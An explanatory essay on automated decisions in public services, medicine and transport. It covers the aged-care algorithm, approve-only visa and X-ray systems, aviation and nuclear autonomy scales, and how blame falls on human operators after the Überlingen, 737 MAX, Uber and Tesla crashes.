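The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on the tool on 26 October 2026, the day benefit cancellations were due to resume. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had administered the system unreasonably. Public information did not adequately explain how the tool turned answers into results, and he called it a "technological black box". The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One called for plain-language explanations, a route to review and published business rules, and the other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

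He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or how often they were wrong. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". This finding concerns whether people have grounds to trust the system, and it could hold even if the system is usually right. One family told him that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. One complaint can show how much a low priority matters, but not how often the algorithm assigns one wrongly.

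The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Critics could therefore say that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch, while the department cited thousands of trials. The Ombudsman welcomed the information about the funding algorithm that the department had published on 6 October, but thought it unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

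The most important of his ten recommendations was to change the law so that officials could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The legal change would let an assessor who has just visited the person at home correct an obvious error the same day, whereas under escalation she has to persuade someone in the department who has never met the person. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

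Parliament has been trying to restore the override for most of the year. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, introduced a bill to let assessors vary a result on clinical grounds. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would also require assessment notices to explain how officials used the tool, and would give everyone assessed since November 2025 the right to a reassessment. Aged Care Insite reports that the bill passed the Senate but stalled when the governing Labor party moved to shut down debate.

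In November a Senate committee chaired by a Greens senator also published an interim report. Its 19 recommendations include changing the law immediately to allow an override at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The article also says that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June, and that over 6,400 had died while waiting. An override would help people whom the algorithm had ranked too low, but it would not create more places and could lengthen the wait for others. The committee therefore needs to justify it as a way of putting the right people first.

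Nobody has yet measured how often the tool is wrong, though it would not be difficult. Experienced clinicians could assess a few hundred randomly chosen applicants without seeing the tool's results, and researchers could then compare the clinicians' assessments with those results. If the tool consistently scored people with dementia too low, for example, that would justify changing the formula as well as allowing overrides.

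### Visas that software can approve but not refuse

Canada's immigration department uses a more cautious kind of automation for visitor visas. It began with applications from China and India in 2018 and extended the system in 2022 to all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada. The system applies rules that officers wrote and others that machine learning derived from past decisions. It picks out the most straightforward applications and finds those applicants eligible, but it doesn't refuse anyone or recommend refusal. An officer still checks for reasons to keep the person out, such as a criminal record, and makes the final decision. Officers assess all other applications in full.

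The department reported that its pilot made eligibility assessments of routine applications 87% faster, but this figure doesn't show whether the approvals were right. The design does meet the most important criterion, because a mistaken finding of eligibility doesn't harm the applicant, and an officer can still catch the mistake if something else looks wrong.

Molnar and Gill (2018), in *Bots at the Gate*, warned that automated immigration systems could reproduce the bias in past decisions, and that applicants often have little means of challenging them. Approve-only automation reduces this danger but does not remove it. If officers readily approved visitors from wealthy districts in the past, a model trained on their decisions may do the same, while equally good applicants from elsewhere wait for an officer. The officer may also treat the lack of an automatic approval as a warning. To test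 for this, the department could take a random sample of applications that the system would have approved and mix them, unmarked, with the others sent to officers. If officers refused many of them, the department would need to find out whether the system was too lenient or the officers too strict.

### Chest X-rays with nothing wrong

Radiologists spend a lot of time on chest X-rays that show no disease. ChestLink, an image-recognition system made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some of these without a radiologist. It issues a report only when it is highly confident that an X-ray is normal, and radiologists read the rest.

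*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested an AI system on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Specialists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, and the system correctly held back 1,090 of them. It missed one of the 617 with critical findings. On this measure, it did better than the original radiologists' reports, which had identified 72% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. The system would have reported only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays on its own, or about 8% of all the X-rays in the study.

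The system would have given 130 people an automatic all-clear, and ten of them, nearly 8%, had something abnormal on the X-ray. The share should be much lower in a healthier group, because most of the patients in the study were ill. A hospital would need to measure the share on its own patients.

In a later study with 1,961 patients, Plesner and colleagues (2024) found that a commercial system could clear about a quarter of the unremarkable X-rays if it had to catch 99.9% of the others, and about half if 98% was enough. The hospital's senior doctors, rather than the software or its vendor, should choose between those settings, because the choice determines how many missed findings the hospital will accept in exchange for less work. The researchers also found that the AI's mistakes were on average more serious for the patient than the radiologists', so counting errors alone would have made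 the software look better than it was.

Normal reports are the dangerous ones to delegate, although the visa model would treat them as safe because they appear to favour the patient. A person wrongly refused a benefit has every reason to object, but a patient with an undetected tumour goes home relieved. An outcome should therefore count as favourable only if the person would be no worse off if it turned out to be a mistake.

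### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has tried the same division of work with a language model. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, an American health-technology company, whose system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The patient answers questions about the medicine and any changes in health, and the system either renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections. The system cannot start a new treatment. Doctors had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could act alone.

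Supporters of letting a system renew prescriptions point out that people often stop taking a medicine because renewing it is a nuisance, and that for a patient with high blood pressure, a gap in treatment can be more dangerous than an unsupervised renewal. Their argument has merit, because refusal or delay isn't a safe default in medicine, though it may be for a licence.

At the launch, Doctronic reported that its treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. This is weaker evidence for safe renewals than the figure suggests, because agreement on how to treat a sore throat is little evidence that the system will notice when a patient's kidneys no longer tolerate a drug she has taken for years. Even if the first 250 renewals in a class of drugs contained no serious errors, that could be by chance, and the true error rate could still be as high as about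 1 in 80.

John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, said that AI working without a doctor's input posed serious risks to patients and doctors. When a system renews stable prescriptions, the weak point is probably the data, since the rules can be fairly fixed. The system depends on what patients report, and a patient may not connect her dizziness with the tablets. For drugs that require blood tests, an up-to-date result would be a better safeguard than a longer questionnaire.

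### The arithmetic of wrongful refusals

Suppose software decides all 100,000 renewals that an authority handles each year for a benefit worth £1,000 to each person. It wrongly refuses 1% of them, or 1,000 people. If review corrects 15% of these refusals, 150 people get their money and 850 do not. Doubling the share corrected to 30% would still leave 700 people without it.

Now suppose the same software may only approve renewals and must pass every other case to an official. In this example, 95,000 people still qualify and 5,000 do not. The software approves 94,500 renewals, 500 of them wrongly. The remaining 5,500 cases are 4,500 people who no longer qualify and 1,000 who do, but whom the software would have refused. Officials spend 15 minutes on each case. They approve 800 of the 1,000 who qualify, but also 225 of the 4,500 who do not. Review corrects 15% of the 200 wrongful refusals.

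| | Software decides every case | Software may only approve |
|---|---|---|
| Cases for officials | 0 | 5,500 |
| Officials' time, apart from reviews | 0 | 1,375 hours |
| Wrongful refusals that stand | 850 | 170 |
| Wrongful approvals | 500 | 725 |

The approve-only system leaves 680 fewer people without money they are entitled to. The 225 extra wrongful approvals cost £225,000, and the officials' time costs £55,000 at £40 an hour. The authority pays about £410 for each wrongful refusal it avoids, which would have cost the person refused £1,000. This excludes the benefit paid to the 680 people, which the authority owed them anyway.

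If a wrongful approval does more than about three times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the 225 extra wrongful approvals do more harm than the 680 avoided refusals would have done, even before counting the officials' pay. A ratio that high is unlikely for a modest benefit, but it may well apply to a gun licence or a dangerous drug, and then an approve-only system is the wrong design.

The result also depends on the officials. If they treat the software's failure to approve a case as advice to refuse it, they might approve only 300 of the 1,000. After review, 595 wrongful refusals would stand, and the authority would have achieved much less with its 1,375 hours. Hiding the reason for the referral from officials would help, though they will soon guess that they never see the easy cases.

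This design would have sent Ms Lane's claim to Mr Shah, which better software might not have done. Her payslips average £1,600, so the program could not have approved her, and it would not have needed to read her employer's letter or recognise that it mattered. Mr Shah would still have had to read the letter himself.

Both columns of the table include the same 500 wrong approvals, and nobody will appeal against them. An auditor checking 1,000 approvals at random would expect to find about five. If the authority then demands the money back from people who answered every question honestly, they face a debt they could not have foreseen, as the Dutch parents did. An authority that wants to call its approvals low-risk should therefore write off its own mistakes, except where the claimant misled it, and include the £500,000 in the cost of the system from the start.

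## Safety-critical work: who is in control and who is blamed

Ms Lane's council can take a week to check a refusal and still pay her the money. The crews of two airliners on a collision course may have less than a minute to act, and a car at 40 mph covers 18 metres every second. At such speeds, a person's formal power to override a system matters less than the time she has to use it. She must notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out before the harm occurs.

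Suppose a car's steering software makes an error that will cause a crash in four seconds. An alert driver needs one second to notice the error, two to understand it, and one and a half to steer clear. She will be half a second late, even if the manual makes her responsible for the car at all times. If she had ten seconds, she could prevent the crash. With only four, the same software is in practice making a delegated decision, because its output takes effect before anyone can override it.

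A driver can't justify a choice she had no time to make, so accountability has to rest mainly with the company that designed the software, the regulator that certified it and the organisation that put it into service, because they had months to consider what would happen in an emergency. Nuclear engineers accepted this long ago. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down within seconds without waiting for approval, and German rules expect automatic systems to handle the first 30 minutes of an accident so that operators have time to think.

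### The aviation and nuclear scales

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, both grade AI by how much of the deciding people keep. EASA set out three levels, each with two parts, in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in 2023, has four levels above zero, which means no AI. They correspond roughly to the four kinds of involvement:

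| Involvement | EASA | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 1A, augmentation | 1, insight |
| Recommendation | 1B, assistance; 2A, cooperation | 2, collaboration |
| Record preparation | No level of its own | No level of its own |
| Delegated decision | 2B, collaboration; 3A and 3B, advanced automation | 3, operation; 4, full autonomy |

At EASA's level 2A, the system also carries out an action once a person has directed it. At 2B it can decide and act under supervision, and the person keeps only part of the authority. At 3A a person steps in only after an alert, and at 3B nobody supervises.

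The same words and numbers mean different things on the two scales. In a nuclear plant, "collaboration" means that software makes a recommendation and a person checks it before acting, whereas in an aircraft it can mean that the software acts. The NRC also reserves "insight" for uses that would not affect a plant's safety or control. A display that summarised sensor readings during an emergency and left out a vital one would not belong at the "insight" level, even though it would only be doing analysis.

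Neither scale measures whether a supervisor has enough time to intervene. If a supervisor at level 2B needs ten seconds to understand a problem that becomes fatal in three, the system is effectively at 3B for that problem, even if it is certified at 2B. A designer would have to compare these two times for each hazard, because the same supervisor may have plenty of time to deal with a slow fuel leak.

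### What the regulators now accept

EASA's work is most advanced for Levels 1 and 2, which cover assistance and teamwork. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal prepares the industry for these two levels, and a second one, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular fields of aviation. Level 3 is at an earlier stage. EASA has released for comment a concept paper exploring it, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

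The NRC has a scale but no list of levels it will approve. It drew up the scale to prepare for applications, and its staff told Nextgov that the aim was to be ready to review and evaluate AI (*Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations*, 2022). In 2024 it agreed on principles with Canada and the United Kingdom that classify AI by how serious a failure would be as well as by autonomy. NRC slides describe these as principles to use when there are no consensus standards. The NRC reports that it was still discussing regulatory and technical questions at a public workshop in September 2026.

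Some existing nuclear guidance doesn't fit an unstaffed plant. Nuclear Engineering International gives the example of guides on keeping control rooms habitable, with clean air and low radiation. If nobody worked there, these guides might need to focus on protecting equipment.

Both regulators have long accepted conventional automation that makes delegated decisions, such as shutting down a reactor in an emergency. They are more cautious about software whose behaviour comes from training data. EASA holds that AI needs additional evidence and controls, and that introducing it cannot lower safety expectations.

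### The Überlingen collision

Neither the Überlingen collision nor the Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved AI. Both involved conventional, rule-based automation.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were converging at the same height near Lake Constance. One controller in Zurich, from the Swiss company Skyguide, was handling both. Each aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with its counterpart on the other aircraft. If the two aircraft get too close, one crew receives a command to climb and the other to descend. Pilots call these commands resolution advisories.

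The official account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air-accident investigation agency. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. In the BFU timeline, one member of the Tupolev's crew points out that "It says 'climb'", and another answers "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The Tupolev's crew kept descending, and so did the Boeing's crew, who were following TCAS. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS commanded the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

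Either source of instructions would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, while the controller's plan was for the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing to stay level. The Tupolev followed the controller and the Boeing followed TCAS, so both descended and collided. Nobody had clearly settled which instruction came first, and FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that investigators found the international rules ambiguous.

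Their broadest criticism was of Skyguide. For years the company had let one controller work alone at night while a colleague rested. Maintenance had also disabled a visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not get through.

EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organisation, had been preparing its *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) before the collision. The bulletin described an earlier case in which a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS, and it urged all crews to follow the advisories. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, made it explicit that pilots must follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

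A pilot who must follow a TCAS advisory at once is carrying out a decision that the software has already made, even though the advisory is formally a recommendation because a pilot usually moves the controls. Requiring immediate compliance makes sense for TCAS, which has one narrow job and coordinates both crews, while a controller may not know that the crews have received an advisory. If one pilot relied on his own judgement instead, the other crew's correct response could become fatal. Extending the rule to every fast system would be a mistake, since few have a task that engineers can test so thoroughly.

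The rule also makes the people who wrote and approved the software responsible for a bad advisory. Engineers have since improved how TCAS reverses its commands when one crew flies the wrong way, and European rules made the new version compulsory from December 2015.

Both the controller and managers at Skyguide were blamed for the collision. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide.

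### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Tupolev's crew knew that they had two conflicting instructions, but pilots of the 737 MAX did not know about the software they were counteracting. Boeing had added a program called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time and could activate repeatedly. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the agreement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator.

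On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's transport safety committee listed the reliance on one sensor and the lack of guidance about MCAS in manuals and training among the contributing factors. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely with the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit.

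Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a problem with MCAS and respond within about four seconds. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The pilots' ability to override MCAS therefore depended on a reaction time that Boeing had reason to doubt.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the electric motor that moves the tail. The crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight did this on 10 March 2019, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel. They switched the motor back on, MCAS activated again, and 157 people died. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. American investigators agreed that it played a central part but argued that the Ethiopian report included too little about the crew's performance.

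Boeing's chief executive suggested in April 2019 that pilots had not completely followed the procedures, but the official inquiries attributed the crashes mainly to the design and its certification, much of which the FAA had delegated to Boeing employees. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once per event. In 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. A jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot, whom prosecutors had accused of deceiving the regulator.

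### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This system did use AI, including machine learning to recognise objects. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

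| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg but classed her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object or a bicycle |
| 1.2 | It identified an imminent collision, but Uber's design held back braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | An alert sounded and the car began to slow down |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

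Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of Herzberg's earlier movements, which made it worse at predicting where she was going. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. A few months before the crash, the company had stopped putting a second employee in each vehicle.

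The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a system nearly always works.

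In 2019 a county prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within days of the crash, but only Vasquez was prosecuted.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. This can happen by accident or by design.

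Her main example is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in 1979. The automatic systems had shut down the reactor and started emergency pumps, but a relief valve jammed open and the cooling water drained away. The operators wrongly thought there was too much water and switched off the pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission later wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

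But the control room had no direct indicator of an important water level, and operators had to infer it from a gauge that gave them false information. Managers had also put up with a blocked filter for weeks. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made matters worse, but she objects to treating their mistakes in isolation from the choices of designers, managers and regulators.

Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate her concept, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Überlingen and the 737 MAX fit the pattern only partly, because official investigators placed much of the responsibility on the organisations. The investigators had months or years to work and access to company records. Journalists usually have neither the time nor the access when they write early news reports, which Elish thinks shape public opinion.

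In the Tempe crash, Vasquez had more control than the Lion Air crew, since she knew what the car might do and had several seconds to brake. She therefore bears some of the blame. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car that hardly ever needed her, and people do that kind of job badly. It had also removed the colleague who might have noticed her phone, so her guilt doesn't explain why hers was the only criminal case.

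### Who people blame when a driver and a car both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether people blame humans more than machines for the same mistake. They used invented crashes because real accidents differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. In these crashes, a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. One drove and the other was supposed to correct errors. Participants rated each one's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

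When the human and the machine both made a mistake, people blamed the human more. The gap was about 17 points in the first study, which had 786 participants, and it appeared whichever of the two was driving. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one, so they did not excuse machines in general. For example, if a careful human was driving and the machine wrongly swerved into a pedestrian, people put most of the blame on the machine.

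Adding a person reduced the blame on the machine or its maker. In the second study, the blame score was 75.6 when a fully automated car hit a pedestrian, but 59.5 for the same failure when a human monitor had also missed the danger. A company could therefore reduce the blame by about 16 points by hiring a monitor, even if the monitor did not make the car safer.

The effect was much smaller in the test with the most representative sample. Awad and colleagues showed realistic newspaper reports to 2,000 people chosen to resemble the US population, and the gap between human and machine was only 2.6 points. An earlier group that read similar reports showed a gap of nearly 11 points, so the choice of participants seems to matter a good deal. A difference of 2.6 points would be unlikely to decide a lawsuit, but it was in the same direction in 82% of the demographic groups.

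These stories said little about whether the human could have reacted in time. IO+'s *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid* reports on a Delft University of Technology study that did consider this. In it, people still gave the driver most of the blame when he couldn't reasonably have avoided the crash. That is closer to what Elish describes, because it separates blame from control.

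### Radiologists who disagree with AI

A radiologist usually has far more time than a driver, and she can reject what the software shows her. Her difficulty comes later, if she was wrong and a jury learns that the software was right. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports these results for the brain bleed:

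| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Participants judged the same mistake by the radiologist more harshly when software had caught it, and less harshly when they learned how often the software itself missed things. The harsher judgement is partly reasonable, because a radiologist who has received a warning has more reason to look again. But that reason is weaker if the software raises many false alarms, and jurors need to know its error rate to judge how much weaker. The participants gave individual views after reading a short summary, whereas a real jury would hear experts and discuss the case.

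*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a trial on treatment advice. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose and rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision was. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. American adults rated the decision 5.45 on average when the doctor accepted standard advice and 4.74 when the doctor rejected it. When the advice was non-standard, ratings did not differ significantly between accepting and rejecting it.

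That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's advice, because a doctor who rejected standard advice also departed from standard care. Comparing doctors who gave the same non-standard dose avoids this problem. American participants rated the doctor 5.16 if the AI had recommended that dose and 4.74 if it had recommended the standard one. The study's 248 German physicians, whose profession supplies the experts German courts rely on, also judged the doctor more favourably when the AI had recommended the dose given. Ratings by members of the German public did not differ significantly. AI approval therefore seems to offer doctors some legal protection, but not with every audience.

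### How blame encourages deference

Suppose software flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and she is right about 97 of them. If she overrides every flag, she misses three abnormalities, but if she follows every flag, she sends 97 healthy people for another scan, with the added worry, cost and perhaps radiation. A hospital could defend either policy, depending on how serious the three abnormalities are. The radiologist herself has more reason to follow the flags, because patients seldom sue over an unnecessary scan, whereas any of the three patients with a missed abnormality could sue, and the software's warning would be in the record.

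She therefore has a reason, besides any automation bias, to defer even when her judgement is better. The same pressure could affect an official whose manager asks for an explanation only when he overrides a system. In driving, Awad and colleagues suggest that people might learn not to correct a machine's mistake, so that the blame stays with the machine.

Radiologists don't always give in to this pressure. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service, found that some were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. They pointed out that they knew the patient's history and earlier images, whereas the software analysed only one X-ray. The study relied on interviews, and none of the radiologists was defending a lawsuit.

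Changing the order of work may also reduce the penalty. In a follow-up to the mock-juror study, Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read a scan once, with the AI's result already available. Only 53% did so when she had read it alone first and then again with the AI. The study had 282 participants, according to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. Drivers and pilots can't protect themselves this way when they have only seconds to act.

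### The Tesla verdict

A manufacturer can be held liable for a crash even when the driver was careless, as a Miami jury's verdict against Tesla shows. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that uses machine learning to recognise the road, and the driver must supervise it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), McGee bent down to look for a phone he had dropped and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. He hit a parked vehicle and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

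In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered the company to pay $42.6 million for its share of the victims' losses and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury still blamed McGee more, assigning him the other 67%, but it did not accept that his inattention fully excused the design of Autopilot or the way Tesla had presented it. Awad and colleagues had expected juries to be too lenient towards manufacturers when driver and machine both failed. One verdict can't refute this, especially as two Californian juries had cleared Tesla over Autopilot crashes in 2023.

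The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The victims' side argues that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash, as Curley (2026) reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*. Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and denies that any defect caused the collision. On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to set the verdict aside, according to Curley (2026) in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, and the court had not ruled.

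Business groups support Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support the company. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the court upholds Tesla's liability, the three states want the court to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Applied to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, this limit would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million and leave the company owing roughly $170 million in total.
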